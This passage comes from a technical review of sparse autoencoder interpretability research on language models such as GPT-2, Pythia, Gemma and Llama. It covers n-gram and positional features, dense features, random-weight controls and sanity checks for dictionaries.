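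To see whether the remaining features were more complex, Dooms and Wilhelm rated the complexity and consistency of 20 features from each of five layer 8 dictionaries, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. A complexity of 1 means a single-token feature, and 5 means deep semantics. Consistency measures how well a feature fits its apparent pattern.

| Dictionary | Complexity | Consistency |
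|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| ReLU with lookup table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with lookup table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The table raised complexity by 1.8 points for ReLU and 1.3 for TopK. But Bloom's dictionary, which has no table, scored 2.5, only slightly below the tokenized dictionaries. It is twice as wide as the others and was trained on different text, and either difference could affect its score. Dooms and Wilhelm describe the ratings as preliminary because of the small sample.

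The better reconstructions support the view that token identity makes up a large part of GPT-2's activations. The share of features that represent token identity, however, depends partly on the dictionary. In the tokenized layer 8 dictionaries for the same model, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token.

### How an n-gram feature arises

For a feature to respond to "don't stop", information about "don't" has to reach the position of " stop". Attention copies it from the previous token, "'t". An MLP unit can then detect the combination. Suppose the unit receives 1 from " stop" and 1 from "'t", and has a threshold of 1.5. Neither token activates it alone, but together they exceed the threshold by 0.5.

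An SAE's encoder can apply the same kind of threshold. Once attention has copied "'t", a dictionary could learn a feature for the pair even if no MLP has combined the two tokens. Training favors this if the pair is common, because one active feature replaces two. An n-gram feature therefore shows that information about the previous token is present at the current position, but not that the model treats the pair as a unit.

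In GPT-2, the first attention layer already favours suitable tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. "Detokenization" is the process by which early layers combine word pieces into representations of words. For one attention head, they write the score that the token at position $i$ gives to an earlier token at position $j$ as

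$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

where $e$ is a token's embedding, $p$ its position vector, $W$ and $b$ come from the head's weights, and $\sigma$ is a normalising factor. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The term with $e_i$ and $e_j$ measures how strongly two tokens attract each other wherever they stand. For "iens", the most attractive earlier token in two of the heads is " sap", which completes " sapiens". For " Jackson", one head ranks " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" highest. The position terms favour nearby tokens.

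Kamoda and colleagues also measured how well each head's token term picks out tokens that form a pair with the current one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best head scored 0.88 and the worst 0.29. So only some heads in the layer seem to help combine tokens.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested both steps in Llama-2-7B. They split single-token words in two, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". Near the end of the model, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word. The model recovered "poor" well (cosine similarity 0.91), but it recovered "error" poorly (0.48) when the word was split into "err" and "or".

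Because both words end in the same piece, any difference must come from the first piece through attention. When Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at layer 1 from successful runs into failed ones, the final vector moved an average of 53% of the way towards the successful word. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that information with the current piece.

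Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second block. Copying activations from the first block had no effect. If Llama 3.1 8B works the same way, Llama Scope should have few n-gram features for word pieces in layer 0 and many more in layer 1, but nobody has counted them.

The same two steps appear in all twelve tested models. They take one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama and Pythia, and five to ten in models that add a learned vector for each position, such as GPT-2. N-gram features may therefore develop more gradually in GPT-2 than in Llama, even with the same dictionaries and detectors.

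The effect is also much stronger for word pieces than for ordinary phrases. On a measure that applies to both, copying the attention output closed 50.8% of the gap for split words, but only 6.2% for sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". N-gram features that span whole words, such as "make sure", may not develop at the same depth.

Busigin and Pinter reject earlier accounts in which the MLP looks up a stored word. Their reason is that weakening the MLP's output at the last piece gradually reduces the match with the intact word. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because shrinking a stored vector would have a gradual effect even if the MLP had retrieved it all at once.

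### Attention outputs in GPT-2 small, layer by layer

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. Their layer 0 is the first block's attention output, so its features can depend on earlier tokens, unlike those at Bloom's layer 0. They rated 30 random features per layer as interpretable or not. They also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 attention heads.

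| Layer | L0 | Interpretable | What the inspected features respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 97% | Single tokens ("of"); the token after "S"; narrow topics such as cars or solar power |
| 1 | 20 | 87% | Single tokens (Roman numerals); the token after "L"; particular nouns |
| 2 | 16 | 97% | Two- and three-token sequences; short phrases ("never been"); entities such as courts |
| 3 | 15 | 77% | One- and two-token sequences; repeated tokens; fragments of phrases about entities |
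| 4 | 15 | 97% | Active verbs; descriptions of what is typical or extreme |
| 5 | 20 | 80% | Induction |
| 6 | 19 | 77% | Induction; active verbs; local topics |
| 7 | 19 | 70% | Induction; phrases that give reasons |
| 8 | 20 | 60% | Comparisons of time, distance and quantity |
| 9 | 21 | 77% | Specific concepts; grammatical links such as "from X to" |
| 10 | 16 | 80% | Physical properties; counterfactuals and tense |
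| 11 | 8 | 63% | Grammatical adjustments; completions of word pairs |

Induction means continuing a repeated sequence: if "AB" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B".

Kissane and colleagues describe layers 0 to 3 as mainly syntactic, meaning that their features respond to single tokens or pairs of tokens. Features become more abstract up to layer 9, and the last layer is mostly syntactic again. Single-token features still appear in the middle and later layers.

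The first layer (layer 0) also has features that depend on much more distant text. One head's top features track long-range context such as headlines and sequential lists. Nine of another head's ten features respond to a token that has already appeared in the text. These repeated-token features don't fit any of the five types, because they depend on whether a token matches one in distant text, not on what that text means.

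A single attention step can produce a topic feature by collecting related words. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature for text about pets in the second layer of a two-layer model. Attention copies information from earlier words such as "dog" and "canine" to later positions. Where the feature is strongly active, these words explain more than 90% of the variation in its activity.

The inspection doesn't show how common each type is. Ten features per head is a small sample, and the selection favours features that depend mainly on one head. The interpretability figures are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 82 to 99.9% for layer 0 and 41 to 77% for layer 8.

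In layer 0's dictionary, only three features are active on an average token, and they preserve 99% of the attention layer's contribution to prediction. But when the reconstruction replaces the layer's real output, the model does noticeably worse at a test of working out which of two people receives something, so the dictionary probably misses some information needed for this task.

### Earlier evidence from single neurons

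Before the open SAE suites, researchers looked for token and phrase detectors among individual MLP neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to pairs that contain only one of the words. It found many that separated the two cases almost perfectly. But in a broader range of text, these neurons responded to many unrelated phrases too. For example, one in layer 1 of Pythia-70M responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

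Adding the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security" separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that early layers represent n-grams through overlapping groups of neurons. Counting n-grams neuron by neuron would miss most of them, while an SAE is meant to give each one its own feature.

They also point out that Pythia's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives the embedding without any attention output. Its neurons can depend only on the current token, so n-gram neurons cannot appear before layer 1. The residual stream after block 0 includes attention output, so a dictionary trained there could still have n-gram features.

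*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. It counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. This test is stricter than looking only at the strongest examples, because it also includes weak activations and cases where a token appears but the neuron doesn't activate.

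The largest OPT model had 5,351 token detectors in its first half, and most responded to variants of one word. No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000, because each added mostly new ones. Models with at least 13 billion parameters had many detectors from the first layer, while in smaller models the number rose with depth and then fell. The results for two- and three-token sequences were similar. Cho and colleagues found the opposite trend, with single-token features becoming rarer in larger models. But the OPT figures are counts of neurons, and larger models have more neurons overall.

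For over 80% of the token detectors, the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream points away from the tokens that activate it. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing information about the current token while promoting likely next tokens. This is compatible with the closeness that Dooms and Wilhelm found, because the model can also remove this information when it processes the token alone.

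Later work found a similar change in the first block of GPT-2 and Pythia. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched models of up to one billion parameters for the smallest set of weights that predicts the next token from the current one alone. About 10 million parameters were enough in every model, and the first MLP held more of them than any other layer. An untrained model showed the same concentration, so part of it may come from the architecture. Because the current token is the only input, these results show bigram predictions, not bigram features.

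Chang and Bergen also found that the first block sharply rotates activations away from the current token's embedding and towards the next-token prediction. The detector based on decoder vectors could therefore confuse a token with its likely successor in early layers as well as near the end of the model.

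## Positional features and features that are almost always active

Positional features are easiest to study in GPT-2's embedding, before any block has processed the learned position vectors. About 50 of the 24,576 features in Bloom's layer-0 dictionary are positional.

### About 50 features for 128 positions

The search for these features can cover every possible input. Bloom trained the dictionary on passages of 128 tokens, so there are 50,257 × 128, or about 6.4 million, combinations of token and position. With the strength $f_i(t,p)$ of feature $i$ for each token $t$ and position $p$, its positional score is

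$$s_i = \max_{p}\; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} f_i(t,p)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. This is the feature's average strength over all tokens, at the position where that average is highest. A feature for "follow" scores close to zero because it is inactive on almost every other token. So does a feature for the start-of-text marker, since the calculation pairs the marker with every position and every other token with the first position.

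The scores drop off rapidly after the first 50 or so features. The high-scoring features vary little with the token, so they track position. Hardly any features at this site mix token and position, which makes sense because the two vectors are only added together here. Later blocks can combine them in more complicated ways.

Each of the first few positions has its own feature, and some have several. Further along, one feature covers a range of positions. This is because the position vectors trace a smooth curve on which neighbouring positions lie close together, though less so near the start. Separate features for positions 80 and 81 would have almost the same decoder vector, and the sparsity penalty discourages such duplicates.

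Before ReLU sets negative values to zero, a positional feature's value rises and falls along the text almost like a sine wave, as one would expect if the curve winds like a coil. Only one peak rises above zero within the 128 positions, so each feature is active in a single stretch of text.

Together, the positional features cover all 128 positions the dictionary was trained on. But GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, and at the later positions the reconstruction is worse than a random vector of similar length. Features for early positions become active again there, and token features activate on the wrong tokens. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" is active on "leep" late in a text.

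Positional features make up only 0.2% of the dictionary, but nearly every token activates at least one. Their firing densities must therefore add up to about 100% or more, an average of at least 2% per feature, compared with 0.05% across the whole dictionary. By contrast, only about one token in 20 activates any of the 331 strict single-token features.

### Position without a position vector

Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Qwen use rotary position encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Each attention head instead rotates its queries and keys by angles that grow with position. If $R(m)$ is the rotation for position $m$, the score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

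$$\langle R(m)q,\; R(n)k\rangle = q^{\top}R(n-m)\,k$$

The angle between a query's rotation and a key's depends only on the distance between their positions. With a rotation of 10° per position, a query at position 7 and a key at position 5 turn by 20° relative to each other, and so do a query at 107 and a key at 105. Because the rotation applies only to queries and keys, the embeddings of these models can't have positional features. The first attention layer is the earliest place where such features could arise.

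Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, explain how attention can still reveal absolute position. These models let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. If the score depends only on distance through some function $f$, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp f(i-j)}{\sum_{d=0}^{i}\exp f(d)}$$

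The sum in the denominator has $i+1$ terms, so the weight depends on the token's position in the text. If all scores are equal, the first token receives a weight of 1 from itself, 1/10 from the tenth token and 1/100 from the hundredth. If the first token is always the start-of-text marker, the attention output contains the marker's value vector scaled by these weights. A feature that responds to the direction of this vector would be strong at the start of a text and then fade.

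This signal distinguishes early positions much better than later ones, since 1/100 and 1/101 are almost the same. Ruscio and colleagues tested how much adding absolute position to distance improved predictions of attention scores. In versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, the improvement was greatest at the first five positions, fell to about a quarter of that over the next seven, and was small after the first 25. In Llama, the improvement was about the same for random tokens as for ordinary text, so it does not depend on meaning.

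Removing the causal mask left between 20% (Qwen) and 51% (Mistral) of the effect at the first five positions. Ruscio and colleagues trace this remainder to position 0, where the token can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends on that token alone. Some of the remainder may come from the token rather than its position. In the first block, queries and keys come directly from the token embeddings, which contain no position information, yet about half of Mistral's effect remains in that block without the mask. The start-of-text marker could explain this, because it always occupies position 0.

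*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) tests versions of NeoBERT, an encoder with no causal mask, so every token attends to the whole text. In the version with absolute position encoding, a probe (a simple model trained to predict one quantity from the activations) explained 99% of the variation in absolute position in the first two layers. In the rotary version, it explained only 10% to 32% across the first five layers. This fits the idea that the causal mask supplies much of the position information in rotary language models.

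### Positional features in Gemma and Claude

SAEs find positional features in Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary position embeddings. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined only the dense features, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, in the model's Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 features. For each dense feature, they measured how far the activation vector extends along its decoder vector and correlated this value with the token's distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop. They counted a feature as positional if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below -0.4.

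Features for position within a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while features for position within the whole text appear throughout the model. Layer 5 has all three kinds. But the method is better at finding features whose activation steadily rises or falls with position, and would miss many like those in GPT-2's embedding. A feature active only on the first 40 tokens of a 1,024-token text has a firing density of about 4%, so Sun and colleagues would not have tested it. A feature active only on a short stretch in the middle of a text would also correlate only weakly with position. The results therefore don't show the total number of positional features in Gemma's early layers.

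Narrow positional features do appear in the early layers of another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. In layers 1 and 2, ten features track the number of characters since the last newline. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line.

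The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a winding curve that partly resembles a helix. Usually two or three neighbouring features are active at once, and together the ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors. This resembles the arrangement in GPT-2's embedding, but the model has to compute the count rather than get it from a learned position vector, because the count restarts at every newline and depends on the lengths of the tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains the curve, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline.

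Image models show a similar difference between learned and rotary encoding. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi et al., 2026) found about 20 positional features among 3,840 at block 2 of a vision transformer with learned position vectors, most of them tied to a narrow band of rows or columns. Rotary vision transformers have no position vector in the residual stream, and their attention layers compute position again in each block. In their early layers, probes identified the row or column of edge patches much more accurately than that of interior patches. The edge may therefore help fix absolute position, much as the first token does in text.

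### Firing density from the first layer to the last

In Bloom's set, the average firing density rises from 0.05% at layer 0 to 0.29% at layer 9, then falls to 0.24% at layer 11. Bloom's fixed L1 penalty is probably not the only cause, because *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) uses a normalised measure and reports a similar pattern for four small BERT models. In those models, the embedding is the sparsest layer, the middle layers are less sparse, and sparsity increases again near the end.

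The average is not very informative about dense features because there are so few of them. Sun and colleagues' figures imply about 105 dense features at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, or 0.6% of the dictionary. But each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so on average more than ten of them are active per token.

Their number and type change with depth:

| Layers of Gemma 2 2B | Number of dense features | What many of the explained ones track |
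|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Brief increases at some layers | Content words; position in sentence, paragraph or text |
| 5 to 23 | Stable | Position, with sentence and paragraph features mostly before layer 10; the current topic in middle layers |
| 24 and 25 | Rises | First letter of the next token; how uncertain the prediction is |

The increases in layers 0 to 4 come mostly from features with firing densities just above 5% or 10%. There is no similar increase above 20%, so Sun and colleagues attribute the increases to variation in SAE training rather than a real difference between layers. Many of these features are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which Sun and colleagues call "meaningful words". Whether a token is in this group predicts the activity of many dense early features fairly well, scoring about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

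In Gemma's early layers, a feature active on a large share of tokens can be a broad token-category feature. For most words, the token alone is enough to tell whether it is a content word or a function word such as "the" or "in". But some features group words differently. One at layer 2 is active on both function words and proper nouns, and one at layer 3 is active only on proper nouns.

The topic features in the middle layers are much harder to label because their apparent meaning changes between texts. For example, two features at layer 12 seem to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

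Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense features are only a product of SAE training. At layer 25, they removed the directions that the dense features cover and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of other features did not have this effect. They did not repeat this test in the first layers.

Early dense features seem to reflect something lasting in the model, because their directions span much the same subspace across layers 0 to 4. Layers 10 to 22 share a different dense subspace. The dictionaries' shared random seed is unlikely to explain this overlap on its own, because randomly chosen non-dense features have almost no overlap between layers. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features.

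### Why dense features come in opposite pairs

Many dense features have a partner whose decoder vector points in almost exactly the opposite direction. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so one feature can describe only the values on one side of a baseline. In each of several dictionaries for GPT-2's layer 8, one of the two densest features is more active later in the text and the other is more active earlier, with firing densities of about 40% and 35%. A count of positional features would include both, although they track the same quantity.

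*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out when a sparse dictionary needs two features to represent a single quantity. With a small L1 penalty, the best baseline is the median. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, the median equals that minimum, and one feature can cover everything above it. Otherwise, the quantity takes values on both sides of the median, and the dictionary needs two features pointing in opposite directions. Neither of these is active more than half the time, which matches the upper limit of about 50% for dense features in Gemma. The match is only suggestive, because the proof covers one quantity under an L1 penalty, while Gemma Scope's penalty counts active features.

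### GPT-2's layer 8 dictionary at other layers

Dorrell also applied Bloom's layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2, unchanged, to activations from other layers, to look for pairs in which one feature is active only when the other is. The best possible dictionary for a set of activations shouldn't contain such pairs. At layer 8, there were none among about 3,700 frequently active features. At layer 6, there were 22 pairs, and 18 of them involved the same early-position feature.

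| Feature in the layer 8 dictionary | Tokens examined | Active at layer 8 | Active at another layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16021 | First 40 positions | 6–38% | 100% at layer 6 |
| 4760 | Later positions | 9–22% | 99–100% at layer 4 |
| 5402 | All positions | 1–3% | 84–99% at layer 10 |

At layer 8, the first feature is active on only some early tokens and almost never later. At layer 6, it is active on all of the first 40 tokens. This may be because the encoder combines a position signal with information about the token. Suppose the feature activates when the total is above 4, position contributes 3 for each of the first 40 tokens, and the tokens themselves contribute between −1 and 2. Then only some of those tokens activate it. If position contributes 6 at another layer, all of them do.

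The dictionary fits these other layers poorly. It leaves 47% of the variance unexplained at layer 6 and 77% at layer 4, compared with 14% at layer 8. At layer 10, it does worse than always guessing the average. Dorrell found no such pairs at layers 7 and 9, so the mismatch was less severe close to layer 8. The experiment shows that a feature's firing density can change greatly between layers even when the dictionary stays the same. It doesn't show that a dictionary trained at layer 6 would have a feature active on every early token, because training there would probably set a different threshold.

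### First tokens, sentence starts and true position

A feature that is strongest at the start of a text may respond to the start-of-text marker rather than the position. In many models, the first token is an attention sink, a token that receives surplus attention. Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. The head that attended most to the marker there gave it 92% of its attention on average, although some heads still gave position 0 a substantial share. When they replaced the marker at position 0 with an uncommon token, no head gave that position more than 5% of its attention on average.

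A feature for the attention sink in Llama would therefore mostly be a single-token feature. Qwen 2.5 adds no beginning-of-sequence marker, and its sink falls on whatever token comes first, so the same kind of feature would be positional in Qwen. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope exclude the marker from training, so their dictionaries are unlikely to include a feature for it.

Qwen also carries information about the first token's identity to later positions. In two heads at layer 5, this identity explains 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of the output at position 64. A feature that reads this output could stay active throughout one text and inactive throughout another, and a labelling model could easily mislabel it as a topic feature.

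Judged by firing density alone, a first-token feature can seem to track something much more widespread. The third-densest feature in the GPT-2 layer 8 dictionaries is active on about 30% of tokens, but its strength is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much lower elsewhere. The weak activations look unrelated and are probably interference from other directions.

Features for sentence starts are also easy to confuse with features for capitalized words, because sentences usually start with a capital letter. At Bloom's layer 0, a feature active on "The" and "However" can only be a token-category feature. In Gemma's layer 5, Sun and colleagues found a paragraph feature that didn't respond to extra newlines added only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. But full stops and newlines often occur together, and many features correlate with the distance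 from both.

Context features can look positional too, because they may stay off for the first few tokens. The amount of available context also affects reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues found that in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error of attention dictionaries rises over the first 100 tokens and is almost flat after that.

The padding test that Gao and colleagues use can help separate these cases if the padding goes between the start-of-text marker and the passage. The activation of a feature for position in the whole text should then change on the same words, while that of a sentence-position feature should stay the same. A marker feature should still activate on the marker. The padding must contain no full stops or useful context, because either could change the other features too.

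## Abstraction by layer in Pythia, with random-weight models as the control

A correct label for an early feature doesn't show that the feature came from training. The current token's embedding is in the residual stream even in an untrained model, so an SAE trained on a model with random weights could still have a clean feature for " follow". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with and without their learned weights. An earlier version had a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

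### Five versions of each model

The models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five versions of them:

- The trained version is the ordinary Pythia model.
- The step-0 version has the weights that Pythia started from, before any training.
- In the fully re-randomised version, Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
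- The partly re-randomised version is the same, except that it keeps the trained input and output embeddings.
- The noise control is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding every time the token appears. Two occurrences of " follow" then have nothing in common at the input.

The three random versions keep token identity but lack most or all of what the model learned, while the noise control removes token identity and keeps the learned blocks.

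All the SAEs use TopK with 32 active features per token, have 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Most models have an SAE at every layer, but Pythia-1B has one only at every second layer and Pythia-6.9B only at every fourth.

### Explanation scores with and without training

Automatic explanation scores had been part of the case for SAEs since 2023, when Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that learned features were more interpretable than individual neurons. That comparison uses the same trained model for both, so it can't show whether the features depend on training.

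For each dictionary, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each. They tested the labels with a method called fuzzing, in which the same model receives passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to predict whether the feature is active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In every model size, the random versions scored much closer to the trained version than to the noise control, which stayed near chance. Most measures of reconstruction quality followed the same pattern. Scores generally fell with depth in the three smallest models, but not in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained version scored lower in the later layers, where its features were often harder to explain than those of the random versions.

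Scores also rose with model size, except in the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that features in larger dictionaries are more specific. The dictionaries grow from 32,768 features in Pythia-70M to 262,144 in Pythia-6.9B, while the vocabulary stays at about 50,000 tokens. The largest dictionaries therefore have about five features per vocabulary item, more than enough for single-token features even in a random model.

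High scores in early layers also require very little SAE training. In Pythia-1B, SAEs trained on one million tokens scored only slightly lower in the earliest layers than those trained on a billion, but their scores fell sharply in later layers. Very small SAEs with four active features per token reconstructed activations much less accurately than standard ones, but their explanation scores were similar.

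Some labels are wrong despite high scores. At layer 28 of the fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, one feature is active on the word piece "thel", as in "Ethel" and a web address that contains "theluckyelephant". Its label, which scored 0.937, describes organisations or places where people gather. At layer 0 of the trained model, a feature for "Kre" in names such as "Kreikas" has a label about words that begin with "Re", and a score of 0.961. If the scoring model receives several passages together, the high scores may simply reflect that the same word piece is marked in many of them.

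### Token distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models' features were simpler, even though their scores were similar. To test this, they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over the vocabulary. They took the feature's strongest examples and added up its activation on each token. If the total for token $t$ is $a_t$, the token's share and the resulting entropy are

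$$p_t = \frac{a_t}{\sum_s a_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on " follow" has $p = 1$ for that token and an entropy of 0 bits. A feature equally active on eight tokens has $p = 1/8$ for each and an entropy of 3 bits. A feature with half its activation on " follow" and a quarter each on " follows" and " followed" has an entropy of 1.5 bits, although it is still a single-token feature.

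Entropy rises with depth in the trained models. It is generally lower in the random models and doesn't rise with depth, while in the noise control it is high at every layer.

The paper also lists two randomly sampled features for each version and tested layer of Pythia-6.9B. The table shows their averages, with the three random versions combined. The entropies are all below 1, even for features spread over many tokens, so they are evidently not in bits and are useful only for comparison.

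| Layer | Entropy, trained | Entropy, random | Entropy, noise control | Score, trained | Score, random | Score, noise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
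| 20 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 28 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

Each average covers only two features, or six for the random-weight models, so small differences mean little. Up to layer 8, the trained model's features are about as concentrated on a few tokens as those of the random-weight models. A clear difference begins at layer 12, more than a third of the way through the model.

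### What high entropy can mean

From layer 16 onwards, the trained features in the table have about the same entropy as those in the noise control, so entropy alone can't distinguish an abstract feature from one with no pattern. Explanation scores help distinguish them. In the random models, features with higher entropy tend to have worse scores. This link is weaker in the trained model, where some features have both high entropy and a high score, meaning they are active on many tokens and still fit a label.

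Features with high entropy need not depend on context. A token-category feature that is equally active on the numbers from 10 to 20 has an entropy of about 3.5 bits, even though it could be computed from the token embedding alone. A positional feature that is active on the third token of every document would also have high entropy. The rise in entropy with depth therefore shows that features become less tied to particular tokens, but it doesn't measure how many depend on context.

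Entropy also doesn't measure whether the tokens are related. A feature split evenly between "weeks" and "months" has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one split evenly between "looks" and "trail", a pair that appears in a feature label from one of the random models. The trained model also has features that mix unrelated tokens, such as a layer 0 feature whose label describes both "inst" and "intim", which have little in common beyond their spelling.

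A feature can have low entropy and still depend on context. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose, for example, would have an entropy near zero if all its strongest examples were on "the". This matters most for large dictionaries, which tend to have more such features.

Poor labels may cause some of the fall in the trained model's explanation scores. All five passages listed for one layer 28 feature are about Procter & Gamble, but its label describes short fragments of words, and it scores only 0.713. A layer 16 feature is labeled as numbers used as identifiers, but its examples include "Hallenbadweg 4" and "Largo Augusto 8", which suggest that it responds to house numbers in European addresses. That would make it a context feature with a token-category label.

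### Which early features need training

Single-token features can survive random blocks because a random transformation doesn't erase token identity. Suppose an activation vector $x$ is a sum of directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but their strengths stay the same. If one of the original directions stood for " follow", an SAE can still learn a " follow" feature with a new decoder vector. A transformer block is more complicated than this, but its residual connection also carries the original vector forward.

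Heap and colleagues consider a second explanation, that random networks make their inputs look sparser. In their toy experiments, a small random MLP produced outputs that were relatively easy to describe with few features, even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. They do not determine which explanation matters more in Pythia.

In either case, a clean single-token feature in an early layer is weak evidence of learned computation. It may depend only on how the tokenizer splits text and how often the token appears, which fits the argument from token frequency. The layer does contain information about that token, so the feature isn't wrong.

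A token-category feature is better evidence of training. With random embeddings, the vectors for "14" and "15" are no more alike than those for any other two tokens, so nothing in the embeddings would lead an SAE to group numbers together. A feature for numbers therefore probably reflects training, but the training may have affected only the embedding table. If the feature also appears in the partly re-randomised control model, the learned embeddings are enough to produce it.

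N-gram features are less clear-cut. A random attention layer still mixes earlier tokens into the current position, so a common phrase could produce a consistent pattern that an SAE can find. N-gram features would show that the first blocks have learned to detect phrases only if the trained model had more of them than the random versions. Heap and colleagues compared entropy but did not sort features into these types.

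The paper also rejects the strongest reading of its results, that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. It claims only that high average explanation scores don't prove that the features are interesting. Its entropy results support this distinction, because they show a difference between trained and random models that doesn't appear in the average scores.

### Random parts in the dictionary

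Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. They tested three restrictions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns when to activate each feature.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each decoder vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
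- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the activation threshold and the decoder.

These results are for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Sparse probing measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

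| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted dictionaries match fully trained ones, but no single restricted dictionary does so on every measure. They base this conclusion on the frozen decoder for sparse probing and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing. Across all the tested layers and models, fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

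The soft-frozen decoder also reached an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. But its restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the vector

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

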